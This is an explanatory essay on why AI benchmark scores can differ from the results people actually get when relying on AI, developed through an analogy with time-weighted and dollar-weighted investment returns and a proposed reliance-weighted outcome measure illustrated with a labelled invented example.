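# AI benchmark scores and the results people get when they rely on AI

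## Two ways to average the same record

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers, companies and buyers use to compare AI systems. Its headline result is usually an average. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that people often treat such scores as compact summaries of what a model can do, and that the scores shape decisions about which model to adopt. But someone who relies on a model needs a summary of how things went when they used it, with the important occasions counting for more. Both summaries can be accurate and still differ, because they weight cases differently.

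Investors have long dealt with a similar discrepancy. A fund's published return differs from the return on the average dollar invested in it, because investors add and withdraw money at particular times.

### What a benchmark score averages

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric is the rule for counting successes and failures on individual outputs and summarizing them as one number. Before researchers used benchmarks to compare machine-learning methods, people used them to choose between computers. In the 1960s, buyers could compare computers by how each ran the same benchmark program, instead of weighing every feature separately.

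Suppose a test has n items and a system scores 1 on an item it gets right and 0 on an item it gets wrong. The item-weighted score is then simply

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where s₁ is the score on the first item, and so on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, and this average as an estimate of how the system would do on new items from the same population. That is a sound inference as far as it goes. The trouble lies in the words "same population", since a user's own questions may come from a quite different one.

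A user who reads the score as a forecast of their own results also assumes that every item matters equally. In a test of n questions, one about the capital of Peru and one about a safe dose of paracetamol each contribute 1/n of the score. *SQBench* (2026), a test of 220 workflow tasks, reports both an equal-weight pass rate and one in which the middle of its three layers of tasks carries 60% of the weight. Indexes that combine several tests also have weights, sometimes very uneven ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely used index of nine evaluations in which accuracy on 3,000 general-knowledge questions counts for 10% of the total, and so does a set of 40 hard science problems. One science problem therefore moves the index 75 times as much as one knowledge question. The people who built the index may reasonably choose such weights, but they didn't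 base them on any user's habits.

The way tasks are weighted can change which model comes first on the same set of test results. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, tested five language models on 100 office tasks. For each task they recorded how long a junior worker needed to do it without AI (2.32 hours on average) and estimated what the job would cost on the market ($6.86 on average). With all tasks weighted equally, GLM-5.2 came first with 17.91 points, just ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus with 17.51. When they weighted tasks by hours of human labor, Qwen3.7-Plus led GLM-5.2 by 34.73 to 30.13, and when they weighted by price it led by 106.50 to 93.51. The three scales differ, so scores can be compared only within each one. This particular reversal may not mean much, because the equally weighted scores were nearly tied and experts had to guess the price of about 80% of the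 tasks.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* weights each task by what it is worth, but even these weighted scores don't show whether anybody used the result. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, makes the similar point that weighted scores in general measure performance, not economic return.

In a test, the system faces every item the designers picked. Raji and colleagues found that the designers of supposedly general benchmarks often built them from whatever material was easily available. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) compares benchmark tasks with everyday use and finds that coding dominates the tests, while broader kinds of collaboration between people and AI get little attention despite being common. The mix of tasks for which people actually use a system, called its deployment distribution, results from their choices about when to ask, what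 to ask, and when not to use the system.

Finally, most benchmarks leave out the person who would use the answer. A program or another model grades the system's output. In the most heavily weighted office-work test in the Artificial Analysis index, the system works through files for up to 500 steps and cannot ask a user questions. Outside the test, someone reads the answer and may misread it, ignore it, improve on it or act on it at once. *Reality Check* (2025) calls the inability to account for how people respond arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking.

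Desai and colleagues raise a separate worry, that a benchmark may not measure the ability its name suggests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on tests of one capability often correlated as strongly with rankings on tests of another capability as with rankings on other tests of the same one. This is a serious problem, but fixing it would not fix the weighting, because a valid test can still average over the wrong occasions.

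### Reliance, stakes and the outside option

Reliance is the degree to which a person's decision or action follows from an AI system's output. It is a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, because a person may have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give reliance a precise form. They imagine a person who has reached a view of her own, then sees the AI's recommendation, then decides. Her reliance level is

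γ = Pr[final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ her own]

A person's reliance level is the probability that she goes with the AI when they disagree. If they disagree on 20 cases out of 100 and she switches to the AI's answer in 15 of them, her reliance level is 75%. The calculation leaves out the 80 cases where they agree, because nobody can tell from those whose judgment she followed.

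Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The same group of people can do both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials and wrong in 25%. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials, which is underreliance. They rightly overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and followed it in the remaining 15.3%, which is overreliance. In total, they responded correctly to the advice in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of it.

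Rates like these are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out right. The study counts this as more underreliance than overreliance, but the two percentages are shares of different sets of cases, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The 1.7% is also an average, and overreliance rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

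Guo and colleagues object to the usual definitions. When a team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems the human should have followed the AI more often, which suggests underreliance. Yet researchers who count the errors in such experiments find that most of the loss came from accepting bad advice, and they conclude that people overrelied. Guo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to judging decisions in hindsight. A person who follows a recommendation that is 90% likely to be right has decided sensibly, even if it turns out wrong. So they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and they separate the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

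The split is useful in practice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw explanations together with a breakdown of the advice by type of input responded correctly in 66.9% of trials, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. They did better because they followed the AI more, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad. With a less accurate AI, following it more could have hurt them. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to read "overreliance" and "underreliance" as descriptions of what happened, not as judgments of whether the person was foolish.

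Stakes are how much depends on the decision someone uses the AI for. Guo and colleagues account for them by measuring errors in units of payoff instead of counting them. In their extreme case, the human and the AI are both useless, so every level of reliance from 0% to 100% does equally badly and no one can be faulted for choosing one over another. In most settings, stakes are hard to observe. The price of a task is only a rough substitute, since a spreadsheet that costs five dollars to make may feed into a decision worth millions.

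The outside option is what the person would have done, and how well it would have gone, without the AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, build their whole notion of an AI system's usefulness on it. Utility, for them, is a difference:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability in the reference state

The reference state can be what the person could do before ever using the AI, which suits questions about learning or loss of skill. It can also be what they could do unaided at the moment they use it, which suits questions about immediate help. Deferring to a system that is right 60% of the time helps someone who would otherwise be right 40% of the time and hurts someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time. A benchmark score cannot distinguish these two users, because the test doesn't measure how well they do unaided.

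### Time-weighted and dollar-weighted returns

Fund managers and their clients face a simpler version of this, since everything is measured in dollars. Suppose a fund gains 50% in its first year and loses 20% in its second. A dollar invested for both years grows to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.20 dollars. A steady return of about 9.5% a year (√1.20 − 1) would produce the same growth. This rate is the time-weighted return, which measures the fund's growth per period regardless of when investors added or withdrew money.

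Suppose an investor puts $100 into the fund at the start and has $150 by the end of the first year. She then adds $900, so she has $1,050 invested when the fund loses 20% in the second year, which leaves her with $840. She has paid in $1,000 and lost $160, although the fund reports a gain of 9.5% a year.

Her dollar-weighted return is the constant yearly rate that matches her actual payments to her final balance. Her first $100 was in the fund for two years and her $900 for one, so the rate r must satisfy

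100(1+r)^2 + 900(1+r) = 840

Dividing by 100 and writing x for 1+r gives x² + 9x − 8.4 = 0, whose positive solution is x ≈ 0.853, so her return is about −14.7% a year. Finance writers also call this the money-weighted return or the internal rate of return.

A rougher calculation makes the arithmetic easier to follow. She had $100 invested in the year of +50% and $1,050 invested in the year of −20%. Weighting each year's return by the dollars invested gives an average of (50 − 210) / 1,150, or about −13.9%, which is close to the exact answer. The good year has little effect on her average because she had little money invested then.

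An investor's return can also be higher than the fund's. Suppose another investor starts with $1,000, which grows to $1,500 in the good year, and then withdraws $900. The remaining $600 shrinks to $480 the next year. Her annual return r satisfies 1000(1+r)^2 − 900(1+r) = 480, so it is about 27.6%.

| Investor in the same fund | Paid in at start | After year one | Final balance | Dollar-weighted return |
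|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the money alone | $100 | nothing | $120 | 9.5% |
| Adds money before the bad year | $100 | adds $900 | $840 | −14.7% |
| Withdraws money before the bad year | $1,000 | withdraws $900 | $480 | 27.6% |

The fund's time-weighted return is 9.5% in every row. The investors' return can differ from it only if the fund's returns vary and the amount invested varies with them. If the fund had earned the same return in both years, the investors would have earned that return too, whatever the pattern of their payments.

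The two figures measure different things, and neither is the true one. *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, requires firms to present time-weighted returns by default. Firms may present money-weighted returns alone only if they control the cash flows and the investments meet a further condition, such as having a fixed life. The reasoning is that a manager who didn't choose when clients sent their money shouldn't get the blame or credit for the timing. But the amount a client actually gains does depend on that timing, which the money-weighted return takes into account. If her money-weighted return is the lower of the two, that doesn't prove she invested foolishly. Ptak (2026) points out in *Mind the Gap 2026* that even investing part of every paycheck can open a gap.

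### The same question for AI

A benchmark score resembles the time-weighted return because it leaves out when people relied on the system and how much. For example, people might use a chatbot for months to settle trivia and tidy up emails, then depend on it for nearly everything during one week of flooding, when the facts change by the hour and its information is out of date. If most of their reliance falls in that unrepresentative week, their results are much better described by an average that weights each use by reliance and stakes, or the reliance-weighted outcome. The item-weighted benchmark score is still useful for comparing systems on the designers' mix of questions. The parallel with funds is imperfect because a fund's two returns come from a single record, while test items and real uses are separate events. A gap between the benchmark score and the reliance-weighted outcome may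 therefore reflect different questions as well as different weights.

If users rely on a system for the work it does best and check or avoid it elsewhere, the reliance-weighted outcome will be higher than the test score, much as the investor who withdrew early beat her fund. If the system is equally good at everything, the weights make no difference. Whether users are worse off also depends on their alternatives. In the week of the flood, a system at its weakest might still have been better than anything else its users could reach.

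## What studies of investors' timing found

*What Are Stock Investors' Actual Historical Returns?* (Dichev, 2007) compared time-weighted and dollar-weighted returns for entire stock markets instead of single funds. Trades between investors don't change the total invested in the market, so Dichev needed only the money that companies pay investors through dividends and share buybacks, and the money that investors pay companies for new shares. He inferred these flows from the market's total value. For example, a market worth $100 billion that returns 10% in a month would end the month worth $110 billion if no money moved in or out. If it ends worth $105 billion, companies must have paid out a net $5 billion, and if it ends above $110 billion, investors must have put money in.

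From 1926 to 2002, shares on the New York Stock Exchange and the American Stock Exchange had a time-weighted return of 9.9% a year and a dollar-weighted return of 8.6%, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. The gap was 1.5 points across 19 international exchanges and 5.3 points on NASDAQ, the exchange at the center of the dot-com boom. Dichev concluded that the equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding stocks instead of safe assets, was probably lower than previously thought. *Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns* (Hayley, 2014) lists gaps that other researchers found with the same method: 1.6 points for US mutual funds, 0.8 for UK funds and 3.6 for hedge funds.

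### Why the dates matter

Keswani and Stolin (2008), in *Dollar-weighted returns to stock investors*, replied that Dichev's findings were not robust. NYSE/AMEX investors trailed the market by 1.8 points a year between 1926 and 1951, but beat it by 0.2 points a year between 1951 and 1977 and by 0.3 between 1977 and 2002. The results also depended on the data used. With a more comprehensive database of UK share prices, a shortfall of 1.1 points for UK investors became an advantage of 1.3.

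CXO Advisory, an investment research site, describes re-tests over 673 overlapping 25-year periods between 1926 and 2006. The average shortfall was 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so investors probably came out ahead in many of the periods. The overlap makes this weaker evidence than 673 separate periods would be, since only three 25-year periods fit into 81 years without overlapping.

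The dates can matter this much even for someone who never tries to time the market. Suppose a saver puts $100 into a fund at the start of each of two years, because that is when she has the money. If the fund gains 50% and then loses 20%, she ends with $200, the amount she paid in, so her dollar-weighted return is 0%. If the fund loses 20% first and then gains 50%, she ends with $270 and her return is 21.8% a year. The fund's time-weighted return is 9.5% a year in both cases, so she is 9.5 points behind the fund in the first case and 12.2 points ahead in the second, although she did the same thing in both. She has more money in the fund in the second year, so she beats the fund's return only if that is the better year.

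### Hindsight bias

The saver's gap depends on luck, but Hayley found that it doesn't average out over many histories if investors respond to past returns. Their dollar-weighted return then tends to fall below the time-weighted one, even when their decisions are unrelated to future returns.

Hayley illustrates the problem with a game. A player stakes $1 and, in each of two rounds, is equally likely to gain or lose 10%. Each round is fair, so the player makes nothing on average, whatever he does between rounds. But his average dollar-weighted return depends on what he does after winning the first round. The first two rows below are Hayley's, and the third is calculated the same way.

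| After a first-round win, the player | Average dollar-weighted return per round | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the money in | −0.25% | $0 |
| Takes everything out | 2.4% | $0 |
| Adds as much money again | −1.1% | $0 |

A player who quits after a win keeps a 10% return. If he instead adds money and plays again, his return is still 10% if he wins but −3.9% if he loses. If he had played again without adding money, a loss would have left his return at −0.5%.

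This happens because the weights in a dollar-weighted return must add up to one. Adding money after a good period increases the weight on later periods and so reduces the weight on the good one. If an investor doubles a ten-period investment after the first period, that period's weight falls from about 1/10 to 1/19, even though the amount invested in that period and the money earned on it are unchanged.

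Investors tend to add money after good returns and withdraw it after bad ones. Adding money makes the earlier good returns count for less, and withdrawing it makes the earlier bad returns count for more, so both habits lower the dollar-weighted return. Hayley calls this hindsight bias, because it changes the weight of past returns. It doesn't change investors' expected wealth, unlike bad timing, which means having more money invested before poor returns or less before good ones.

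Hayley (2018), in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects*, estimates how large the bias should be. Suppose returns are random, and in each period investors add w times the amount by which the latest return exceeded the average. If σ² is the variance of returns, then

dollar-weighted return − time-weighted return ≈ −wσ²/2

The gap grows with the square of volatility. In his simulations, doubling the volatility of monthly returns from 4% to 8% made the gap about four times as large, although nobody could have timed those returns well or badly.

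### Separating bad timing from hindsight bias

To separate the two effects, Hayley rebuilds the historical record month by month. He first sets every month's return to the long-run average and assumes no money moves in or out, so the two kinds of return are equal. He then enters the first month's actual return and recalculates the dollar-weighted return, then enters that month's actual flow of money and recalculates again. He repeats both steps for each remaining month.

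When he enters a flow, all later returns are still set to the average, so the flow can't yet have been well or badly timed. Any change in the dollar-weighted return must come from reweighting past returns, which he counts as hindsight bias. When he enters a return, its effect depends on how much money earlier flows had left in the market, and he counts this as timing. In 1929, for example, investors added new money equal to 9.4% of their holdings. Entering this flow lowered the dollar-weighted return by 0.06 points because it reduced the weight on the strong returns of the 1920s. The extra money also increased the effect of the crash years that followed, which was bad timing.

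For NYSE/AMEX stocks from 1926 to 2002, Hayley attributes 0.95 points of the gap to hindsight bias and only 0.21 to bad timing. When he adjusts for the long upward trend in returns over those years, the timing effect is between a loss of 0.12 points and a gain of 0.04. The split depends on the average return he assumes at the start. He attributes 0.67 points to hindsight bias if he assumes 8% a year, 1.19 if he assumes 12%, and almost none if he assumes 5%, which is far below what stocks actually returned.

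For NASDAQ, by contrast, he attributes 4.0 points of the gap to bad timing and 1.0 to hindsight bias. Investors put in new money equal to 8.6% of the market's value in 1999 and 13.7% in 2000, just before prices collapsed. Adding four more years of data reduces the timing loss to 1.8 points, largely because flows near the end of a record have the most influence on the weights of later returns. The bad timing looks like a real and expensive mistake, but the evidence comes from a single episode.

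Kandel, Wohl and Braverman, in *The (Bad?) Timing of Mutual Fund Investors*, also found evidence of bad timing. In US stock funds between 1984 and 2003, higher inflows tended to precede lower returns, so investors as a group earned less than they would have by buying and holding. Hindsight bias can't explain this link because the returns came after the flows, though the dot-com crash may account for much of it.

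Muñoz and Vicente's *Hindsight effect* applied Hayley's method to US stock funds from 1990 to 2016. It attributed 1.09 points of the total 1.80-point gap to hindsight bias and 0.71 to bad timing. Hayley objects that it used each fund's own average return over the whole period as the starting assumption. If returns have been above that average so far, the remaining ones must be below it on average. Money that follows good returns will then seem to arrive before bad ones, even in random data. He estimates that this mislabels 0.60 of the 0.71 points, about a third of the total gap, as bad timing. His own figure of 0.21 points for NYSE/AMEX used the same kind of starting assumption, so it may also be too high.

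He also makes the fair point that it is odd for researchers who doubt that anyone can easily predict the market to accept so readily that large groups of investors consistently mistime it by accident.

### Morningstar's 1.2 points and its critics' 0.10

The best-known estimates of the gap come from Morningstar, an investment research firm. In its 2026 study of nearly 23,000 US funds, Ptak estimates that the average dollar invested in them earned 8.7% a year over the decade to the end of 2025, while the funds returned 9.9%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for US stock funds and 1.1 points for municipal bond funds, about half of those funds' return.

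Some newer funds had far larger gaps. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the average dollar in the first bitcoin exchange-traded funds lost about 5.8% a year, although the funds gained 8.5% a year. In buffer funds, which use derivatives to keep returns within a set range, the average dollar did better than the funds.

The press often treats the gap as the cost of bad decisions. Institutional Investor's *Returns Gap Shows Investors Can't Stop Chasing Performance* attributes a loss of nearly $4 trillion to poorly timed trades. Morningstar once encouraged this view with its article *Proof Fund Investments Are Poorly Timed*, but Ptak now warns against treating the gap as definitive proof that investors are fallible.

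The dollar figure is especially easy to misread, because Ptak's method can show a timing-related shortfall even when returns are the same every year. He calculates what the funds' initial assets would have grown to if left alone, then adds the money investors put in and subtracts what they withdrew, without counting any growth on those amounts. The funds actually held about $3.8 trillion less than this, and he calls the difference timing-related. Suppose $100 earns 10% a year for two years, and the investor withdraws $50 after the first. She ends with $66 in the fund. Left alone, the $100 would have grown to $121, and subtracting her $50 gives $71. By this method she has a timing-related shortfall of $5, which is what her $50 would have earned in the second year if she had left it in the fund.

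Combining all the funds into one pool also mixes the effect of timing with the effect of moving money between stocks and bonds. During the decade, investors withdrew a net $1.6 trillion from US stock funds, which returned 13.3% a year, and put a net $1.5 trillion into taxable bond funds, which returned 3.0%. Someone close to retirement may sensibly move savings from stocks to bonds to reduce risk. This lowers the pool's dollar-weighted return even if the timing of the move made no difference within either fund. Such moves may help explain why the overall gap is three times the gap for US stock funds.

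Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) re-examined Morningstar's previous study, which covered 2015 through 2024 and had also reported a gap of 1.2 points. Using the same sample, they estimate in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns* that bad timing cost investors only 0.10% a year.

Morningstar subtracts the funds' total return from the dollar-weighted return and reports the whole difference. Fulkerson and colleagues count only the part that arises because investors bought before poor returns as a cost of timing, and exclude the part that arises because they bought after strong ones. One of them, Riley (2026), explains in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* that if all fund returns were random, investors who chased past winners would tend to have a large gap, but there would be no reason to expect them to end up poorer for it. According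 to CXO Advisory's *Don't Mind the Gap?*, an earlier draft gave a similar result, putting the cost of timing at 0.03 points a year for 2013 through 2022, when Morningstar's gap was 1.7.

The correction also casts doubt on one of Morningstar's lessons for investors. Ptak finds wider gaps in more volatile funds and advises investors to be realistic about the patience such funds require. That may be good advice, but Hayley's formula predicts wider gaps in volatile funds even when returns are random and patience makes no difference. Although the estimate for all investors together is 0.10%, Riley accepts that particular people and funds may have lost a lot through bad timing.

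Neither calculation includes what investors did with the money they withdrew. Advisor Perspectives' *The Trial of Barry Ritholtz* (2025) gives an example in which two investors each put $10,000 into a fund that returns 5%, 10% and 5% over three years. Both withdraw their money for the second year and put it all back for the third. One leaves it idle and ends with $11,025. The other earns 20% on it elsewhere and ends with $13,230, more than the $12,128 she would have had by staying in the fund. Both have a dollar-weighted return of 5% a year in the fund, compared with the fund's own 6.64%, so both have a gap of 1.64 points.

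A gap between two averages does not by itself show bad judgment. Judging these two investors would require knowing what they could reasonably have expected when they moved their money, and what else they could have done with it.

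## Weighting AI outcomes by how much people relied on them

An investor can work out her dollar-weighted return because her account records how much money she had in the fund and when, but people keep no such record of their use of AI. The reliance-weighted outcome was devised for this reference and is not an established statistic. It mainly shows what someone would need to know to decide whether a system served its users better or worse than its test score suggests.

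### The formula

Take every occasion on which someone uses a system. Let v be the result per unit of stakes, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let the weight w be reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by stakes. Then

reliance-weighted outcome = Σwv / Σw

An answer has no weight if the user ignores it or if nothing depends on it. The formula is the counterpart of the rough calculation for the fund investor, which weighted each year's return by the dollars she had invested that year. The exact calculation has no counterpart here because answers don't compound as returns do.

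The weighted average differs from the plain average of the same uses by

Σwv / Σw − E[v] = Cov(w, v) / E[w]

where E stands for the plain average over all uses. To see why, divide both sums by the number of uses, which turns the weighted average into E[wv] / E[w]. Subtracting E[v] leaves (E[wv] − E[w]E[v]) / E[w], and the top of that fraction is the covariance of w and v. It is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

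The gap is negative if people rely on AI most, and with the most at stake, when its results are worst. It is positive if they do so when the results are best, and zero if the weights and results are uncorrelated. It equals the correlation between the weights w and the results v, times the standard deviation of v, times the standard deviation of w divided by the average of w. A large gap therefore requires uneven results, uneven weights and a correlation between them.

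The identity is familiar in statistics. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) shows that the error of a self-selected sample's average equals the covariance between being in the sample and the outcome, divided by the share of the population in the sample. This is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

We can measure benefit instead of accuracy by subtracting from v the result the person would have got without the AI. If she follows the AI with probability r and otherwise does what she would have done without it, using the AI changes her chance of success by r times the difference between its accuracy and her own. Multiplying this change by the stakes gives her expected gain or loss, and dividing the total by Σw gives the gain per unit of stakes for which she relied on the AI.

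### An example

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant answers routine and emergency questions. Users can also get answers in other ways, which work better than the assistant in emergencies.

| Questions | Assistant is right | Outside option is right | Share of test | Share of use | Stakes | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 96% | 85% | 95% | 80% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Emergency | 70% | 90% | 5% | 20% | 10 | 0.9 |

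The test score is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 70, or 94.7%. Out of 100 uses, the 80 routine questions have a weight of 0.5 each, or 40 in total, and the 20 emergency questions have a weight of 9 each, or 180 in total. The reliance-weighted accuracy is (40 × 96 + 180 × 70) / 220, or 74.7%.

The assistant is 11 points better than what users would otherwise rely on for routine questions, and 20 points worse in emergencies. Its average benefit is 9.5 points on the test's mix of questions, but −14.4 points when weighted by reliance and stakes, so users would have been better off without it.

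This result depends heavily on how much people rely on the assistant in emergencies. If their reliance there were 0.05 instead of 0.9, the weighted benefit would be +4.8 points. The low reliance would offset the tenfold stakes, so every use would have the same weight and the covariance would be zero. The benefit would still be lower than on the test, because emergencies are more common in actual use. If people never followed the assistant in emergencies, the weighted benefit would be +11 points, higher than on the test. At an emergency reliance of 0.11, it would be zero.

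The result depends just as much on the alternatives. Suppose that people without the assistant would get only 50% of emergency questions right, perhaps because they can't reach anyone who knows better. The weighted accuracy is still 74.7%, far below the test score, but the weighted benefit is now +18.4 points, compared with +11.5 on the test's mix, so the benefit gap is positive even though the accuracy gap is negative.

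The weighted average should be reported with the total. A person who asks one routine question a year and a person who asks thousands both have an average benefit of +11 points, though the assistant has helped the second person much more. In the original example, users lose 31.6 units of stakes per 100 uses. With emergency reliance at 0.05 they gain 2.4 units, and with no emergency reliance they gain 4.4. The total also avoids hindsight bias, since later reliance can't change how much an earlier use counts towards it.

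### Where the gap comes from

The example's fall from 94.7% to 74.7% has several causes, which are easier to see when the calculation adds them one at a time.

| What the average takes into account | Accuracy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The test's mix of questions | 94.7% | +9.5 points |
| The mix people bring | 90.8% | +4.8 points |
| That mix and the stakes | 77.4% | −11.1 points |
| That mix, the stakes and reliance | 74.7% | −14.4 points |

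The stakes account for about two-thirds of the fall in accuracy, and the choice of questions people ask accounts for about a fifth. The covariance formula applies only to the last two steps, because it compares two averages of the same uses, while the first step compares different sets of questions. The split also depends slightly on the order of the steps, since reliance accounts for 2.9 points instead of 2.7 if it comes before stakes.

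The table assumes that the assistant does as well with real users as on test questions of the same type. But a frightened user may leave out a crucial fact or misread a correct answer. If such mistakes reduced emergency accuracy from 70% to 60%, the weighted accuracy would fall to 66.5%. Reweighting the test scores could not reveal this drop, because the results with real users would differ from the scores themselves.

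The table also assumes that users follow right and wrong answers equally often within each type of question. Out of 100 emergency answers, a user with a reliance of 0.9 would follow 63 of the 70 right ones and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. A more discerning user might follow all 70 right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Her reliance is also 0.9, but if everyone were like her, the weighted accuracy would be 81.1%. Being able to tell right answers from wrong ones reduces what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases. Measuring it requires data on individual answers, since averages for each type of question don't show which answers users followed.

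Weighting questions by their stakes alone can make a system look better or worse. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) examines systems that answer questions about medical images. It calculates the largest share of the workload that a system could answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. When questions of low, moderate and high potential harm were given weights of 1, 3 and 9, that share roughly halved on the SLAKE dataset at an error limit of 20%, but rose slightly on GMAI-MMBench. A language model drafted the harm tiers and the researchers reviewed them, so the sizes of these effects depend on how accurate the tiers are.

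### Where the investment analogy breaks down

A dollar is the same unit in every account, so dollars can be added. Engineers who compare processors also have a natural unit, the instruction. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) explains that if test programs differ in length, an average of instructions per clock cycle must weight each program by its number of instructions, because the total running time depends on that number.

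Reliance has no such unit. The reliance level that Guo and colleagues define assumes that a person already has a view, but someone who asks a chatbot because she has no idea what to do has no earlier view to abandon. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance with two measures, relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance, rather than a single number. A different way of measuring reliance could change the ratio between the 0.9 and 0.5 in the example, even though those figures look as precise as sums of money.

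Why people rely on an answer also matters. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) that one person may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because the interface encourages deference regardless of the answer's quality. The formula treats both cases the same. The second person would probably have accepted a wrong answer just as readily, so her good record doesn't reliably predict how her next emergency will go.

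Benefits to some people also may not offset harms to others in the way that investment gains offset losses. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, 30 percentage points more than with no treatment. But the first saves 30 patients in 100 and kills nobody who would have lived, while the second saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. They observe that doctors systematically prefer the first.

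Richens and colleagues define harm as the loss compared with what would have happened under a default action, and prove that

gain over the default = expected benefit − expected harm

Anyone who objects more to harm than to a missed benefit of the same size can subtract an additional multiple of the harm. This adjustment is reasonable, but the formula doesn't determine the multiple. The reliance-weighted benefit in the example doesn't include the adjustment, so the two treatments would score equally.

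Scoring every answer as right or wrong also hides how much worse some mistakes are than others. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the answers of 21 language models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different distributions of severity. The milder errors were mostly failures to retrieve the right fact, while fabrication was more common among the severe ones. A better version of v would therefore grade the damage each answer does. Stakes describe how much could go wrong on an occasion, and severity describes how much of that the error puts at risk.

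The outside option raises a harder problem, because nobody can observe the same person handling the same emergency both with and without the AI. A randomized experiment can estimate how often people would have been right unaided, but that average doesn't show whom the AI harmed. In the example, the outside option is right in 90 emergencies out of 100 and the assistant in 70. Those figures would be the same whether the assistant made 20 right decisions wrong and corrected none, or made 30 right decisions wrong and corrected 10 others.

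In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require her to choose from it. The system harms her decision if she would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist. The researchers assume that an expert who can find the right answer on a longer list would also find it on a shorter one that includes it. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert is right on her own and the shortlist omits the right answer, so they can estimate how often it occurs from unaided decisions. No experiment can verify this assumption, and a weaker one that experiments can check gives only upper and lower limits on the harm. They also find a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two studies of human decisions. A chatbot that gives free-form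 advice doesn't restrict its user to a shortlist, so these results don't directly apply to it.

Finally, using an AI system can affect the results of later use, whereas one investor's deposit hardly affects what a fund earns. An early mistake in a conversation can mislead both the user and the system later on. Heavy use may also weaken people's own skills, so that they do worse without the system. Suppose years of using the assistant reduced people's unaided accuracy in emergencies from 90% to 60%. Measured against this lower accuracy, the weighted benefit would rise from −14.4 to +10.2 points, and the assistant would look useful because its users had become worse at coping without it.

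### Who should set the stakes

The example gives emergencies ten times the stakes of routine questions, but that ratio is a choice. *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness in language models, weights severe, moderate and mild areas of use 3:2:1. With a ratio of 3 instead of 10, the assistant's weighted benefit would be −6.8 points instead of −14.4. *HALF* also moves a use to a higher tier when the context warrants it, so translating a medical consent form or an asylum application counts as severe. The stakes thus depend on the circumstances of each use, which a test designer often can't know.

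Users know more than benchmark designers about when they rely on AI. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) criticized leaderboards, which publicly rank models by test score, for ignoring things users care about, such as speed and cost. They suggested letting each user decide how much weight to give each factor. To find weights for a whole group, they proposed asking people what they would pay for an improvement, or inferring their preferences from the models they use. They recognized that people may choose a model without complete information, which is a serious problem when weighting outcomes by reliance. If people rely on an assistant in emergencies because they overestimate it, inferring its value from their choices would treat their mistake as evidence that it is valuable.

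*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lets users choose their own weights. It uses 135,634 judgments from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. About 30% of the questions concerned software and AI development. The ranking of models on home maintenance questions had a correlation of more than 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the ranking on data processing had a correlation of only 0.60. Three Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20. The overall ranking would therefore badly mislead someone choosing a model for data processing, although someone with home maintenance questions could safely use it. Personal weights still leave out other people the decision affects, such as a doctor's patients.

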